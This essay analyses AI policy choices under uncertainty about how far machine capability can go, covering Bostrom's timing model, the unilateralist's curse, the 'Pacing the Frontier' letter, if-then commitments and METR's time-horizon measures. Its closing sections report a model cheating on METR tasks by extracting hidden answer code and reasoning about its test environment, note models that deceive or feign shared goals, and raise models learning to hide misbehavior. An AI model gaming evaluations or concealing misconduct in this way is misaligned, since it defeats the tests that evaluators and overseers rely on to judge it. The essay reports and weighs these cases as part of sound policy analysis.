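- Under a third approach, it is indeterminate whether any of them is permissible.

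Greaves thinks the last of these comes closest to explaining why such decisions feel uncomfortable. Anyone can pick at random between two options known to be equally good, but in these decisions nobody knows that the options are equally good.

But she is not sure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people manage without being paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

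Mogensen compares the bednet charity, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with one that spends about $7,500 on an average wish for a seriously ill child. He argues that even someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets. Nearly all the difference in expected value comes from the distant future, where a tiny change in the risk of human extinction could outweigh the lives saved. If the evidence allows such a change in either direction, the maximality rule permits both donations. He admits that he can't prove the range of reasonable probabilities is that wide, and he is inclined to believe that the bednets are better.

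The argument is stronger for AI policy, where changing the risk of extinction may be the purpose of a choice instead of a remote side effect. But for the same reason, there is more evidence about whether the choice raises or lowers that risk. Testing models before release has a much clearer connection to it than distributing bednets does.

### Attempts to escape cluelessness

Orthodox Bayesians hold that a rational person has to settle on one probability, however rough. If that probability is p = 0.3, the staged policy is best and the choice is settled. Greaves allows that this view may be right. Anthony DiGiovanni disagrees in *Should you go with your best guess?*, arguing that suspending judgement differs from having a best guess that further evidence could easily change.

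DiGiovanni also argues that our evidence about the long-run effects of our actions is too coarse for us to say which action does more good. In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran an essay competition for critiques of this argument and received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, found promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

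Several essays argued against the maximality rule. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who puts the probability that an AI pause would reduce existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. Most of that range favours the pause, but the rule permits supporting it, opposing it or doing neither, just as it would if the odds were exactly even.

Magnus Vinding's essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible probabilities, so a verdict should not depend on exactly where someone draws it. The maximality rule permits accelerating when the probability range is 0.02 to 0.6, but raising the lower end to 0.04 rules it out.

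Vinding proposes degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. For p between 0.02 and 0.6, the staged policy scores 0.95 compared with accelerating and 0.22 compared with restraint. A score above 1 would mean that the two ranges do not overlap, so the staged policy is strongly preferred to accelerating but only weakly preferred to restraint.

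However, in a table with two worlds, the midpoint equals the expected value at the middle of the range, here p = 0.31, so the policies rank as they would for a Bayesian using that single probability. The ranking still depends on the ends of the range. If the upper end were 0.98, the middle would be 0.5 and the staged policy would tie with restraint. Jesse Clifton, another of the judges, doubts that anyone can define the ends clearly enough for such a formula to guide action.

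The winning essay, by Elliott Thornley, uses random choice to rule out some options. Suppose the list also includes a milder form of restraint, worth −1 in a bounded world and +8.5 in an unbounded one. If p could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.6, no single policy beats it at every value in that range, so the maximality rule permits it, although it is never the best of the four. But a planner could choose restraint with 60% probability and the staged policy with 40%. The expected value of this mix is −0.8 in a bounded world and +8.8 in an unbounded one, which beats the milder restraint in both.

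Thornley's argument supports rejecting policies that are never best and choosing one that is uniquely best at some p. But accelerating, restraint and the staged policy all meet that condition, so the argument narrows the options without deciding among these three. Clifton thinks that being best at some p is very weak support for a policy. His example is an employee of a relatively responsible AI laboratory. Staying might be best on one reasonable estimate but terrible on another, under which the employee should leave to campaign for a pause.

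Another proposal, *bracketing*, is to set aside the effects one cannot assess and decide based on the rest. In its "bottom-up" form, a planner asks how a choice affects each person, ignores everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the others. In the "top-down" form, the planner looks for the largest group of people for whom the total effect is clear. Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up form in 2025, but one of the prize-winning essays defends it on the grounds that our reasons to help come from individual people. Mogensen replies that it isn't always clear who counts as the same person when our choice affects who will be born.

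When a choice has a small, definite benefit in a bounded world and an unknown effect in an unbounded one, bracketing by person leaves out most of the people the policy was supposed to help, because the same people could be in either world. A programmer who would gain from open weights if capability is bounded might die because of them if it is not, so the effect on that programmer is unclear and bracketing excludes it. Bracketing by period of time could work better, since the benefits of the next year or two may be clear even if the later effects are not. But it would favour releases with quick benefits, however great the later danger might be.

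### When people agree on the facts but not on values

People who agree on p could still disagree about what to choose, because the values in the table depend on whose interests count. A *person-affecting* view counts only people who already exist, while an *impersonal* view also counts everyone who might live in the future. The person-affecting view gives more reason for speed, as Bostrom noted in his 2017 paper on openness.

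In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when launching superintelligence would increase the life expectancy of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everybody, launching it at once is better than never launching it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. A limit on what AI can do for medicine therefore makes a high risk much harder to justify, even for people who want to live longer.

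Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose the risk is 5% today and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives existing people an average of 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 expected years of life. After a ten-year delay the risk is only 1.7%, but the average falls to about 1,080 years because many people have died.

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work, but his model extends easily to a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives. If other dangers pose a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the same delay raises humanity's chance of survival from 95% to about 97%. This planner would therefore favor the delay, although none of the facts have changed.

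In Bostrom's model, existing people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk (about 0.105 here). This gives 19%, so they should launch immediately at a risk of 5%. For the planner who cares about survival, the limit is b/(b + r), where b is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. This gives 0.9%, which would take about 16 years to reach.

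By assuming a constant death rate, Bostrom overstates how much life existing people would lose in a short delay. He notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of some 8 billion people, while his model uses 2.5%. At the lower rate, existing people would each lose about 50 expected years from the ten-year delay instead of 250. They would still be worse off, but if the initial risk were higher, the correction could make waiting better for them too.

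The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the initial risk is 20%, the same formula favours an immediate launch for someone with 10 years left and a wait of about four years for someone with 60. Giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. By contrast, someone who thinks that life beyond about 70 adds little value should favour a longer delay, since the young would risk their normal lifespan for extra years that matter less. Bostrom rejects that view because people might value those years much more if they were healthy.

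Caring less about the distant future can favour launching superintelligence either later or earlier. It favours delay if superintelligence only makes life longer, because the extra centuries are far away. If superintelligence also makes life much better, impatience to enjoy that life can favour an earlier launch.

These differences can remove a sign reversal. Suppose a planner who counts only existing people values accelerating at +12 in an unbounded world instead of −20, because an earlier cure for ageing outweighs the added danger. Accelerating is then the best policy in both worlds, and the planner no longer needs to know p. The original table would still apply for a planner who counts future generations. The two planners have much less reason to disagree in a bounded world, where faster progress helps people now alive without endangering future generations.

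The models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* often favour a pause of months or a few years once developers have a system ready to deploy, because they could then study the real system and make it safer quickly. The paper therefore does not recommend a general rush, and Bostrom sums up his position as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes. In reply to critics, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could have a voice in a "moral parliament" of different views.

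In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65. Someone alive today can therefore have a selfish reason to want delay if they think the danger is high enough.

Selfishness can also make people accept more danger. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that actors who value their own survival should accept even more. He therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, if a technique lowers the risk from 30% to 15%, an actor who would accept 20% might now launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

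## When any one actor can act alone

Someone less careful can undo a planner's careful choice. If several developers have similar models and one publishes its weights, everybody gets them, even if all the others decided not to publish theirs.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any one of several actors can make a choice alone, too many harmful choices result, even if every actor wants only what is best for everyone. Each actor estimates the value of the choice with some error, and the most optimistic actor, whose estimate is usually too high, decides for all of them. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth.

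In the 1850s, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin decided that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Suppose a choice is worth −1, so nobody should make it. Each actor's estimate of its value has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A single actor makes this mistake with probability 0.16. If N actors make independent errors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8413ᴺ, which is 0.58 for five actors and 0.82 for ten.

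Larger errors make this worse. If the standard deviation of the errors is 2, at least one of five actors goes ahead with probability 0.84. Estimates of the ceiling on machine capability probably have large errors, because there is little evidence about it.

AI developers' errors are not independent, however, since they read many of the same forecasts and test results. If they all relied on one forecast, they would all be right or all be wrong, and having more of them would add no risk:

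| Number of actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

### Who acts first when beliefs about the ceiling differ

The release described earlier, worth +1 in a bounded world and −9 in an unbounded one, breaks even when the probability of an unbounded world is 10%. Suppose five developers put that probability at 5%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 55%. At the average of 30%, the release has an expected value of −2. But the developer who puts it at 5% expects a gain of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 and publishes, and would do so even if the other four became more worried.

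If a choice is good only when machine capability is unbounded, the actor who expects the most capable machines acts first. The government most convinced that superintelligence is close might be the first to sabotage a rival's data centres. Actors can speed up AI development whether they expect capability to stay limited or not. A company that expects AI to remain an ordinary product sees little reason to wait, while a government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage may hurry to develop it.

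Developers disagreed publicly about open weights in July 2026. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign that month's industry letter in favour of open models. Three days later, Anthropic warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though it said it had never called for a ban on open weights. Anthropic can keep its own weights private, but it cannot stop another developer from publishing a similar model.

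The curse is most damaging when a choice is irreversible, such as releasing model weights, because only developers who hold back can reconsider. If the five actors in the first example reconsider every year, with new and independent errors each time, the probability that at least one has gone ahead is 58% after one year, 82% after two and 93% after three. Bostrom and colleagues add that the problem is milder for reversible choices but still exists, because undoing them takes resources and the harm may occur before anyone notices it.

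### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share what they know, require stronger evidence before acting alone, or let the group decide. This table compares several such rules for five actors with independent errors:

| Rule | Chance that a choice worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a choice worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an estimate above 0 may act | 58% | Over 99% |
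| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Anyone with an estimate above 1 may act | 11% | 97% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The actors average their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

Averaging works best here, but it depends on the actors having different information. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the average wrongly favours the harmful choice rises from 1% to 10%. Developers may also be unwilling to show each other their evidence, and some of it may be dangerous to share. People can still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

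Members of a group can make a decision together without agreeing about the facts. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who should vote on AI is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project is a bad idea may never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can is likely to favour going ahead. Someone who thinks frontier AI is too dangerous to build probably won't start a frontier company. A national law can bind every company in one country, but the most optimistic country can still go ahead.

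Actors can each set a higher bar without communicating. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, where choices are as likely to be good as bad, the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. But everyone has to use it. If one of the five actors in the table still acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of a harmful choice rises from 11% to 23%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that sensible actors would set a higher threshold for acting of their own accord. Suppose 15 scientists each consider publishing the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist's impression of it is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a good impression publishes, a harmful paper is 99% likely to come out.

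A rational scientist notices that her decision matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which suggests that they had bad impressions of the paper. But if everybody stayed silent for this reason, she would learn nothing from their silence and could trust her own impression again. In the essay's solution, each scientist with a good impression publishes with a probability of about 15%.

By the essay's formulas, a harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Even perfectly rational actors therefore do much worse when each acts alone than when they decide together. Few companies are likely to decide at random whether to release a product.

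### Objections

One objection is that people are already too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that a rule of conformity would add to the many pressures against dissent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have made history better. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

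The best examples of people who were right to act alone also tend not to fit one of the model's assumptions. Schindler didn't need to set a higher bar for acting when others disagreed with him, because many of them weren't trying to do what was best for everyone. And a dissenter whose discovery is wrong usually does less lasting harm than a developer whose dangerous model thousands of people have copied. One reader of the essay suggests the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would preserve the independent opinions that make a group's judgement useful.

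Institutions often control the curse without anyone having to think about it. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and Armstrong wrote that future AI would fit all three categories.

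A rule that protects against one reckless actor can also let one timid or stubborn actor block something good. If all five actors must agree, a choice worth +1 fails 58% of the time, exactly as often as a choice worth −1 goes ahead when anyone may act. A joint AI slowdown has this problem because one leading developer can defeat it by continuing. Unanimity is therefore a good rule for deciding whether to release dangerous weights but a bad one for agreeing to slow down.

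Voting and averaging also fail if the members share a bias. Suppose all five actors are companies that would profit from the choice, and this raises each estimate by 1. A choice worth −1 then looks neutral on average, and either a majority vote or an average approves it half the time. Adding more companies with the same interest doesn't help. The group needs members who wouldn't profit from the choice, such as public officials or the people who bear the risk.

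### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking for a way to decide together. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. More than 1,100 people signed the letter at first, and 1,324 had signed by 2 August, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

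The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi considers this one of the letter's strengths, because people can support it without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. Someone who thinks an unbounded world is only 10% likely can still want the tools to exist.

Some staff at AI companies blame competition, rather than mistaken optimism, for the pace of AI development. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that each company and country gains by accelerating even if humanity would be better off with a slower pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which better information alone would not solve. The unilateralist's curse could make it worse, since a company that underestimates the danger has even less reason to wait. A binding joint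 decision would address both problems.

The companies responded favourably at first. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed that pacing might be necessary and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic welcomed the letter. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that by September, after Amodei's own call for pacing, the three companies were discussing safety and an industry standards body.

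Coordination soon faced a challenge under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of AI development would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

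Officials doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Official guidance from 2014 already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't clearly cover agreements on development speed or release timing. The companies can therefore share some of their evidence more safely than they can jointly decide on pace.

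The suspicion of a cartel is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits as well as the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Having a public body set the pace would reduce this conflict of interest, and the signatories did address their request to the government.

President Trump opposes pacing, although Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

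The American dialogue with China is the closest thing to the international effort in the letter. Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing this information could bring their estimates of the danger closer together, but each country would still decide alone how fast to develop AI.

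People who support pacing also mean different things by it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define it as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. They published their first proposals a week after the letter. In November, Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) still described a "fragile consensus" behind an idea that nobody knew how to carry out.

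The United States may not need China's agreement to start slowing AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A slower American frontier would give them less to copy, so limits on American companies' computing power or automated research would probably use up only part of the lead. If this is right, one country could slow the frontier by itself for a while, but its lead would limit how long.

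## Building options that hold up in both worlds

The rules for choosing under uncertainty can only rank the policies they are given. If every one of those policies does badly in one world or the other, looking for a better policy may achieve more than arguing about the ranking. The staged policy in the payoff table did well in both worlds, but its payoffs were invented. A real plan would need features that produce such results.

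### Searching for the conditions of failure

Planners usually begin with a forecast and choose the plan that suits it. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, is an early account of *robust decision making*, which begins with a plan instead. Planners have a computer run the plan through a very large number of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, then revise the plan and run it again. People with opposite forecasts can work on the same plan, because the runs include both forecasts.

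The book's main example is about economic growth and pollution. Fixed pollution targets did badly in futures where they were very expensive to meet, so Lempert and his colleagues added a "safety valve" that relaxes a target if meeting it becomes too expensive.

A developer could use the same steps to plan the release of a strong model. The release in the earlier example was worth +1 in a bounded world and −9 in an unbounded one, compared with offering the model only through the developer's own service. The developer first plans to sell access for a year and then publish the weights if its safety tests find nothing dangerous. Waiting lowers the benefit from 1 to 0.8.

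This plan has two weak points. In a bounded world, a false alarm eliminates the whole benefit. In an unbounded world, the tests may miss a danger, because a model that looks harmless in testing may be able to do more if someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it better tools (Karnofsky, 2024, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*).

The developer therefore revises the plan. Before publication, outside testers train the model further, as a criminal might, and an alarm leads to a second round of tests instead of a permanent refusal. The revised plan takes longer and lowers the benefit to 0.7.

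| Future | Publish at once | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, tests find nothing | +1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Bounded, tests give a false alarm | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Unbounded, ordinary tests find the danger | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded, only further training reveals it | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Unbounded, no test reveals it | −9 | −9 | −9 |

The revised plan does harm only in the last row. Let m be the chance that every test misses the danger in an unbounded world. Ignoring false alarms, the break-even probability of an unbounded world is 0.7/(0.7 + 9m), which is 44% if m is 10% and 13% if m is 50%, compared with 10% for immediate publication. Much of the argument is now about how good the tests are, which is easier to investigate than the ceiling.

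But the method finds failures only in futures that somebody thought to include. This table leaves out the possibility that a rival publishes a similar model in the first month, in which case waiting protects nobody. Someone still has to judge how likely the last row is.

### Keeping a choice reversible

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 why it can be better to wait even if acting now looks worthwhile. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the land once it is developed, so building now gives up the chance to use what people learn in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping that chance *option value*.

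If the probability of an unbounded world is 8%, publishing the model at once has an expected value of 0.92 − 9 × 0.08 = +0.20. Waiting a year and learning for certain which world we are in would raise this to 0.92 × 0.8, or about +0.74, because the developer would publish only in a bounded world. If the developer learned nothing, waiting would be worth only +0.02. Assuming no false alarms, waiting is better than publishing at once if it has at least a 26% chance of revealing the danger in an unbounded world. A developer that wants to wait should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn.

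Choices can also become less reversible over time. A company can switch off an online model in minutes, but this becomes much harder once hospitals and banks depend on it.

Restraint can also be irreversible. A government that pauses while its rival continues may never regain its position, and in an unbounded world the rival's victory could be as permanent as the publication of a model's weights. So both supporters and opponents of racing can claim that their policy keeps options open.

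### Commitments that wait for a capability

Karnofsky's paper describes *if-then commitments*. If a model has a stated capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model until they are ready.

In his main example, the *tripwire* is the ability to advise a malicious person on making a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months but no special expertise, and the advice would have to give them a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them.

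Such a rule can appeal to people who disagree about the limits of machine capability. Those who think the capability will arrive soon can expect important protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect the rule to require little more than testing.

In a bounded world, the burden of unneeded protections depends on the *buffer*, the distance below the tripwire at which the protections take effect. Developers mostly use tests that are easier than the dangerous task. A model that answers biology questions badly is unlikely to replace an expert, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide somebody through the laboratory work. A cautious developer adds protections once a model answers the questions well. If AI then levels off inside the buffer, the developer keeps maintaining protections against a danger that never arises.

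Karnofsky also suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause that lets a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. This keeps careful companies from falling behind, but it removes the protection in a close race, when accidents are most likely. He doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause supports this view. He thinks regulation will be necessary. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, so his doubts about company promises carry some weight.

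The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what if-then commitments people would have written in 2020. One likely trigger was an AI system that deceives people or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have now done this or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause. One could reply that researchers have since learned that such behavior is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe, but a company that moved every trigger just before reaching it would give the same excuse.

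### When splitting the effort fails

A planner who doesn't know which world we are in might divide the effort between the two. For example, a funder might have $2 million and two projects, one useful only in a bounded world and the other only in an unbounded one. If the first million spent on either project produces 3 units of value in the world where it is useful, and the second million produces 1, splitting the money yields 3 units in either world. Spending it all on one project yields 4 units in one world and nothing in the other, an average of 2 if the worlds are equally likely.

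If a project instead achieves nothing until it has the full $2 million, and is then worth 4, splitting the money yields nothing in either world.

Racing for a national lead can work like this. In the earlier example from RAND's model with a large prize, each country got 50.5 if both were cautious and 45.5 if both raced. If a government does just enough to provoke its rival into racing, but not enough to keep up, and so has a 35% chance of being first, its payoff is 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 1 − 5, or about 30.7. This is worse than either a full race or mutual caution.

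Partial secrecy is also hard to maintain. If a developer shares a model's weights with 50 partners, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The developer takes on much of the risk of publishing the weights, but most people get none of the benefit unless the weights leak.

Even well-funded projects can undermine each other. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that people who want the United States to concentrate on frontier breakthroughs assume that rivals will find them hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. A government that does both might export what rivals need to catch up. Similarly, a foundation that pays for open releases can undo the work of another that pays to keep the same kind of model closed. Splitting resources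 works better when the projects don't interfere with each other, as when one agency helps hospitals adopt AI and another prepares for accidents.

### RAND's national strategies

RAND has published several strategies meant to help the United States however far AI advances. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller borrow from the Cold War, when each superpower tried to ensure it could survive an attack. They want to make the AI industry and its infrastructure more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

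Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six archetypal strategies. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists their goals:

- keep the technological lead, responsibly
- spread AI through the American economy
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks
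- make AI safe at home
- share the benefits among Americans
- share them with the rest of the world

Spreading AI through the economy is most attractive if the technology levels off, while a technological lead is worth most if the technology keeps advancing. According to the summary, no single strategy is enough, and the government should keep adjusting its plans with the help of a permanent national strategy centre.

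Mazarr and Agachi also recommend several "no-regret" steps as a foundation. Hardly any policy has zero regret in both worlds, and in policy debates the term usually means only that a step is worth taking in each. A strategy centre might meet this weaker standard, since it costs little and would be useful whether AI advances quickly or stalls.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. He recommends that countries prepare to contain these accidents and recover from them, which he argues could help a country overtake the winner of the race to advanced AI.

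If AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner loses 95 of that to accidents, the winner gains 5 a year. A runner-up that starts two years later but has 5% lower accident losses gains 9.75 a year, and its total gains overtake the winner's about four years after the winner started. If the winner loses only 20 a year to accidents, it gains 80 a year and the runner-up gains 81, so the runner-up catches up 162 years after the winner started. Jackson's argument therefore works best when accidents use up nearly all the benefits. It also depends on the winner being unable to stop others from using AI, which may not be true in an unbounded world.

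The Rideout strategy recommends making the AI industry more resilient, a plan that looks safe but can help in a bounded world and do harm in an unbounded one. In a bounded world, protecting data centres against hackers and saboteurs might cost 1 unit and prevent 3 units of damage. In an unbounded world, it prevents the same damage but also makes it harder for anyone else to stop a project that is about to lose control of its AI. If losing control would do 100 units of damage, and the protection raises the probability of that by more than two percentage points, the recommendation does net harm.

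Frelinger and Mueller expect resilience to deter conflict, which would count in its favour if they are right. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. A country that protects its data centres would then also give its rivals reason to believe that no dangerous project is running there.

Protecting hospitals and the electricity supply doesn't have this drawback. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. They wanted three things in place before such a crisis: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. An exercise can't show that these would work against a superintelligence. If they failed, the government would have wasted money,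 but it wouldn't have made the catastrophe more likely.

### What a usable trigger would need

Staged releases and conditional commitments both depend on a trigger, a measurement or event that prompts a change of course. The trigger must be observable before the harm occurs, hard for companies to game, and binding on those who would rather continue.

The best-known candidate measurement is METR's *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had explained in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve that relates success rate to task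 length lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
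|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

A rule requiring a pause at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have taken effect under two of these methods but not under the standard one. METR did not consider any of the three results robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

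A time horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR measured. METR (2026) notes that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software could handle only 10 to 24 minutes of visual work. A trigger should therefore be tied to the dangerous ability instead of a general score.

METR released new tests in November that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks should extend the range of the measurements, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder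 to measure.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and models can complete only much shorter tasks. If he is right, a trigger based on benchmarks would often take effect too early. Acting early would be wasteful in a bounded world but might provide useful extra time in an unbounded one.

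Companies could also game the measurement. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, and that their topics were public. A company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the trend also rests on six years of results and on other datasets. But a trigger depends on an accurate figure for one model. It would also give the company a reason to aim for a low score instead of a high one.

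A trigger that waits for visible misbehavior could also miss the most dangerous models. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. METR was reassured that the model's misbehavior was easy to detect, but says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it.

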